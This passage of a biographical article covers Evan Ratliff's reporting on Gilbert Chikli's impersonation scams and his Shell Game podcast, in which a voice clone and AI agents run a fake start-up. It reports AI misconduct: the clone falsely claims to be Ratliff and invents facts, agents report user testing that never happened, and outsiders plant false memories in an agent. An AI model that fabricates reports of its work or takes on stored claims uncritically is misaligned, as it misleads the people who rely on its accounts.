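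That seems right. The passport is weaker evidence than it looks, because the name on it was hardly an alias. Lulu called the Congolese diplomatic passport legitimate, and Ratliff had described it in 2016 as being in Le Roux's own name. "Solotshi" is only an extra name in the middle. The arrest is also weaker evidence than it looks, since Satoshi stopped writing more than a year before it. Shortly before his sentencing, Le Roux told the judge that he hoped to build a bitcoin miner, a machine that earns new coins by doing calculations for the network. That would be an odd ambition for somebody who already had a million bitcoins, though he might have said it to hide them.

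Ratliff had tied Le Roux to E4M through a date of birth and a website's ownership records. He found no comparable evidence for Bitcoin, only similarities between Le Roux and Satoshi, many of which other programmers of the time would have shared. Nobody has settled the question since. In April 2026 the New York Times said it had identified Satoshi, but Roberts (2026), in *The New York Times says it found Satoshi Nakamoto*, was not convinced.

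### Persona

Ratliff's podcast Persona: The French Deception (2022) is about Gilbert Chikli, a French-Israeli swindler who also made money under other people's names, mainly by telephone. In 2005 he began calling employees of French banks and companies, posing as the head of their organisation. He told them to expect a call from the secret service. A supposed agent then said that terrorists were moving money through the company, that the employee could help to stop them, and that nobody else must know. One Paris bank manager took €358,000 in cash to a café and handed it over in the toilets.

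A French court convicted Chikli in his absence in 2015; by then he was living in Israel. That year, callers posing as Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister, began asking rich people for money to ransom French hostages, saying the state could not be seen to pay. Some targets got a video call from a man in a silicone mask of Le Drian, sitting in a badly lit imitation of the minister's office. The gang took more than €50 million. Chikli denied being involved, but a Paris court sentenced him to 11 years in prison in 2020.

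The demand for secrecy probably mattered more than the mask, though the mask is what people remember. A victim could have ended the fraud at once by calling the real chief executive or ministry, but the callers had given a patriotic reason not to.

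## Shell Game: a voice clone and a company of AI agents, 2024 to 2026

By 2024 Ratliff had reported for years on people who posed as someone else, most recently the telephone swindler in Persona, but he had stayed away from chatbots. These run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained to predict text, which lets them converse and follow instructions. Ratliff told the podcast host Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026) that there was so much hype about chatbots that he saw nothing for a journalist to add. He wondered whether an immersive experiment, like Vanish, might give him a way to report on them.

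Ratliff started playing with a voice clone, which software makes from recordings of a person speaking. His first needed only a couple of minutes of audio. He connected it to ChatGPT and his phone line and had it call his wife as a joke. She knew he had cloned his voice but not when the clone would call, and she immediately started laughing. Ratliff also found the recording very funny, but it gave him "a very strange feeling about the world", and he decided to have the clone talk to other people.

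The result was the first season of Shell Game, six episodes that ended on 13 August 2024. Apple, The Atlantic, The Economist and others named it one of the year's best podcasts, according to the show's own publicity.

### Calling as Evan Ratliff

On each call, software turned the other person's words into text, the language model wrote a reply, and another program read the reply aloud in Ratliff's voice. This process caused pauses that often gave the clone away. Ratliff controlled the clone with a prompt, written instructions on what role to play and how to behave. Radiolab's *Shell Game* (2024), which rebroadcast parts of the season, includes some early calls to customer service lines. For these, he had told the clone little more than to have a problem suited to the company. On one call, it complained about slow internet. On another, it gave the account number 123456789 and, when that failed,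 tried 987654321.

The season moves from customer service and telephone scammers to a second copy of the clone, then to therapists, colleagues, and finally Ratliff's friends and family, including his daughters and father. He had been sending the clone to work meetings since April, so the calls overlapped more than this order suggests.

For the season's conversations between two clones, Ratliff gave both the same facts about himself, including his children's names. One clone would ask about the other's children by name and hear that they were doing soccer and art. The other would then ask the same question, and the first would answer with the same names and activities. Neither remarked on the coincidence, which Ratliff says a human child would have noticed.

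Each reply was a good answer to the one before it, but the clones had no way to check whether the whole conversation made sense. An instruction to watch for oddities might have helped, though a person doesn't need to be told to do that.

The clone did better when it had a definite job. It called Chris Giovinazzo, a lawyer and old friend of Ratliff's, to ask whether Ratliff's AI calls were legal, since the US Federal Communications Commission had recently declared robocalls with AI voices illegal. Giovinazzo knew he was talking to the clone and played along. He thought Ratliff was probably in the clear but should be careful. Ratliff was out at lunch during the call, and later judged the conversation about as good as one he would have had himself.

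Ratliff also had the clone interview Nikhil Gupta, the chief executive of Vapi, whose software he was using. Working from Ratliff's notes, the clone covered in 15 minutes most of what he would have asked, but it missed chances to follow up. Gupta told it that the pace of change was "mostly scary". Ratliff wondered afterwards whether people talk more freely when they know nobody is listening.

When Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor called to interview Ratliff about the podcast, the clone answered. It told him that it was the real Ratliff, that it ran on GPT-3, and that the six episodes had titles such as "AI Family Ties" and "The Future Isn't Real". Ratliff told listeners that he was using "GPT 4.0" and that the titles were "entirely fabricated". But the season finale, released a week later, was titled "The Future Isn't Real". The clone may have found the phrase in the episode summaries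 Ratliff gave it, or he may have liked the invention and kept it.

Ratliff told Radiolab that cleaning up such errors and apologizing took up close to 90% of the time the clone might have saved him.

### The people who were not told

Ratliff owed some of those apologies to people who had not known they were talking to a machine. The hardest case to defend involves a therapist he calls Rebecca, whom he found through the online service BetterHelp and paid roughly $90 a session. He gave the clone his long biography and listened on mute, sweating through his shirt. The clone falsely told her that an earlier therapist had diagnosed a tendency towards perfectionism, and she spent part of the session on where it came from.

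Rebecca noticed the odd delivery and the delays about halfway through. She guessed that her client was too anxious to speak and was typing answers for a bot to read. She carried on because she didn't want to drive him away from therapy. Ratliff appeared in person at the next session to explain and apologise. He says she was unnerved but not angry.

Ratliff answers the objection by saying that he went back to people, apologised, and got their permission to use the recordings. He also says the discomfort was part of the subject, because he wanted to capture what people will feel when such agents are everywhere. That is a fair reason for surprising a friend, who can laugh or hang up. It is a weaker reason for surprising Rebecca, who was making a professional effort on behalf of a client who wasn't there. Permission given afterwards can cover broadcasting her words, but she had no say in whether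 to take part.

Ratliff owed scammers less honesty, although he points out that some of them work in compounds they cannot leave. He kept a phone line open for them after the season ended. He once told the clone to discuss only classic rock, starting with whether the caller preferred Pink Floyd or Led Zeppelin. He estimated that about one caller in 50 gave in and had the conversation. In a more worrying experiment, the clone passed the voice identification check for his own bank account.

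### A company with one human

Season two ran for eight episodes, from 12 November 2025 to 21 January 2026, and began from a prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, quotes him saying in early 2024 that there would be a "one-person billion-dollar company" thanks to AI. Several news outlets have since decided that MEDVi, a two-employee seller of weight-loss drugs, more or less fulfils the prediction, but Forrester doubts it. Ratliff had run a start-up with human employees for years, and proposed to try one with AI employees.

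His new employees were AI agents, language models connected to tools such as email, a phone line or a web browser. Ratliff began building the company, HurumoAI, in June 2025 with Maty Bohacek, a Stanford undergraduate and published AI researcher. Radiolab's *Shell Game* (2025) credits Bohacek as the show's technical adviser. The two used a platform called Lindy, which eventually cost nearly $1,000 a month.

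Two of the agents, Kyle Law and Megan Flores, were Ratliff's co-founders. Kyle was chief executive and Megan ran marketing. Ash was responsible for the product, Tyler for sales, and Jennifer Nauro for human resources. Each could make phone calls and send emails and Slack messages, and some appeared on video calls with a computer-generated face.

At first Ratliff and Bohacek thought the agents might build the company on their own in a week, or in five minutes, but the agents did nothing. These agents act only in response to a trigger, such as an incoming email, a Slack message or a calendar alert, so Ratliff had to set up triggers for everything.

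He then couldn't stop the agents from talking, because each message triggered replies from other agents. When asked about its weekend, an agent would say it had gone hiking near San Francisco. Another would praise the trail, a third would reply, and the conversation would continue until the company ran out of Lindy credits. Ratliff eventually dealt with this by writing limits into the prompts, such as telling agents to contribute to a discussion only once or twice.

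HurumoAI was a better test of AI colleagues than of Altman's prediction. Ratliff told Greenberg he saw no reason a one-person company worth a fortune couldn't be months away, but he expected its founder to be a programmer directing coding agents, without a simulated head of HR. Such a founder would avoid the office life that caused most of HurumoAI's trouble.

### How Kyle Law acquired a past

Each agent had a memory. Kyle's was a Google document called "Kyle's memory". The system added an account of everything Kyle did, and Kyle consulted the document in each new conversation. By February 2026 Ratliff thought it was about 300 pages long. Nobody was sure which pages the agent read each time, and Bohacek had trouble making it read particular ones.

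Kyle's original prompt described it as a start-up type who was thinking of co-founding a company, but included no biography. When Ratliff phoned and asked Kyle about its background, the model made up a plausible one, with a degree from Stanford and two earlier start-ups, one of them in financial technology. The system then recorded the call in the memory document. The next time someone asked, Kyle retrieved the Stanford degree from that document and repeated it, which added another entry.

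The document recorded what people and agents said, with no way to tell whether it had happened. Outsiders could therefore also add to Kyle's past. Ratliff says that strangers who wrote as if they already knew Kyle fooled it every time. In Shell Game's bonus episode *Kyle vs. the World* (2026), Kyle reminisces with one correspondent about an escapade with a shopping cart and promises to phone another who claimed to be its mother. Such exchanges could also enter its memory. Ratliff periodically had to remove falsehoods from the documents.

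This is also a security problem for any company that lets such agents deal with the public. Kyle was much harder to fool when somebody openly asked it to keep a secret. Mat Honan, the editor of MIT Technology Review and a friend of Ratliff's, offered Kyle confidential information on condition that Ratliff did not find out. Kyle refused and reported Honan to Ratliff.

Bohacek thought the memory documents were a poor substitute for learning. In the season finale, *Launch* (2026), he says the agents have no sense of time, the underlying model doesn't change with experience, and it is unclear whether they have any stable self beneath the assigned role. Ratliff compares the agents to a person who can't form memories and has to leaf through a journal before every conversation.

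### What the agents did well and badly

The agents did build a working product, a web app for procrastinators that they named Sloth Surf. A user who is about to waste half an hour on YouTube types in what they were going to watch, and an AI agent looks at it and emails them a summary. Ratliff wrote none of the code. The app came out in early November 2025 and had 2,000 users by the middle of the month, though many of them must have come from the podcast, which started at the same time.

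Kyle was good at finding investors to pitch. Given a single instruction, it could search the web for venture capitalists interested in AI, list more than 100 in a spreadsheet, and write to each one, all in about 15 minutes. Some of the addresses were wrong, but Ratliff thought a human assistant would have made the same mistakes.

The talks with investors went worse. One, who had expected a human founder, called it "a bit disrespectful" and turned off his camera. Another asked whether Kyle was AI and hung up shortly after hearing that it was. Even Flo Crivello, the chief executive of Lindy, refused to talk to an agent built on his own platform. He later told Ratliff that he had wanted to meet a user. About a year after its founding, HurumoAI had raised no money.

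The agents' worst fault was inventing work. One would phone Ratliff unprompted to report that the company had done user testing and had 200 users, when there had been no testing. He had hardly yelled at another adult in years, but he yelled at the agents several times in six months. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, he guesses that 10% of what they told him was made up. He had to work out which claims were false, which would be a nuisance even at a much lower rate.

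The agents were also poor managers. HurumoAI hired a human, Julia, to work on social media after an AI avatar interviewed her. Unlike Rebecca, she and the other applicants knew they were dealing with AI. The agents would give her a task and then forget about it, which made it hard for them to check her work. Bohacek suspected that she had understood their weaknesses and tricked them.

Kyle had more success on LinkedIn, where it collected over 300 connections with posts about hiring and hustle. LinkedIn's marketing department invited Ratliff and Kyle to address its staff, and more than 500 people attended. LinkedIn banned Kyle the next day because its rules don't allow bots.

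Ratliff doubted that the agents made HurumoAI efficient. Lindy emailed him estimates of the time he had saved, including 21 hours and 40 minutes over 326 tasks in one week, or about four minutes a task. He questioned how the savings were calculated, and the figure presumably leaves out the hours he spent correcting the agents' memories and reading thousands of emails. But the agents were cheap, and he thought many companies would accept bad workers at that price. At the end of the season he gave his own job to his voice clone, leaving the company with no humans.

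### Judging HurumoAI by Ratliff's own rule

Ratliff told Greenberg that he often warns people about AI experiments that "if you don't know what the prompt is ...". His example was a test in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let an AI run a vending machine. He said that without the full prompt, nobody can tell how much of the result was "a stage play", and that a single word in the prompt about being philosophical could eventually turn a conversation philosophical.

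*A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes HurumoAI as an experiment to evaluate what AI agents can and can't do. By Ratliff's rule, much of it is hard to evaluate. He gives only a loose paraphrase of Kyle's original prompt, and a model told to be a start-up founder will talk like one, so Kyle's bluster may come more from the role than from the technology. At the launch party, Ratliff first told the agents to celebrate. He found the result dull and raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, until some of them produced gibberish. The scene is funny, and he tells listeners how he produced it, but it isn't evidence of how agents behave at work.

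The practical results are stronger evidence. The app worked, the emails went out, and no investor paid. The invented user tests fall in between. Ratliff didn't want the agents to invent tests, but an instruction to act as an energetic colleague with news to report might have encouraged it, and he didn't run the same agents with a different prompt to find out.

The findings also reflect the agents available in 2025. Ratliff often switched models and by February 2026 preferred the newer versions of Claude, but said that his AI employees, unlike AI programmers, had not fundamentally improved. Agents have since become much better at paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) measured how often agents completed real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent did so 2.5% of the time. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing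 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. An agent that good would probably be far more useful to HurumoAI. But a freelance project ends on delivery, so the index is a weaker guide to whether agents can now remember earlier conversations, such as what they told an intern the week before.

### Ratliff's views in early 2026

Ratliff describes himself as "not really pro or anti" AI and always sceptical. He was impressed that people with an idea but no programming skills could now build things, which he could not do when he had the idea for The Atavist. He was less impressed by agents that book restaurant tables, which he thinks solve a problem few people have. He hardly uses AI outside the show because he prefers to do things himself, and he gives no moral reason for avoiding it.

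He wants people to ask why AI systems imitate humans and flatter their users. He says both behaviours come from post-training, when a company shapes the behaviour of a model that has already learned to predict text. Companies could train models differently, and he thinks they choose not to for "commercial reasons and other reasons". He partly blames the people who rate the models' answers, because they like plausible nonsense.

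Ratliff worries about scams and calls voice cloning perhaps the most effective scamming technology ever invented. He says criminals already copy people's voices from social media and use them to beg relatives for money, though he admits the evidence is mostly anecdotal because almost nobody counts these crimes. In his own tests, by 2026, he could make a clone and connect it to a phone in 15 minutes. For the simplest kind of clone, the leading company, ElevenLabs, only required the user to tick a box confirming the speaker's consent.

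Ratliff's biggest concern is that a few large companies control the technology. Thousands of smaller firms sell products built on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and he thinks either company could destroy many of them in a day by offering the same products. Bohacek is more hopeful that good rules could spread the benefits, and Ratliff says talking to him helps balance his worry.

Ratliff finds it "a bit ridiculous" to worry about whether present models are conscious, though Megan sometimes behaved as if it were uncomfortable. When he offered it Kyle's job, Megan said it didn't want to go behind Kyle's back, and it often ended such calls by claiming to have another meeting. Ratliff suspects that the training data contains many people who escape uncomfortable conversations this way. He supports research into whether models are conscious, but doesn't think anyone can yet distinguish an agent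 that feels discomfort from one that performs it. If he is right, Megan's behaviour can't prove or rule out that it felt discomfort. When Greenberg suggested that machines might one day slide into consciousness without anyone being able to tell, Ratliff replied that "people like me just won't believe them".

Ratliff is also sceptical of predictions that AI will destroy humanity, and traces this to his 2001 interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Recalling it 25 years later, he said Yudkowsky had told him that the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses ours and change becomes impossible to foresee, was five years away. He acknowledges that the experience biases him, and concedes that one missed date is weak evidence against the danger itself. He told Greenberg that a forecaster of this kind has to be right only once, and that if it happens five years from now, "joke's on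 me".

Season two ended with a bonus episode on 25 February 2026, in which Ratliff and Bohacek joined the hosts of another podcast to debate whether AI will take people's jobs. Bohacek was there as the expert, and Ratliff, according to the show's description, was just accompanying him.
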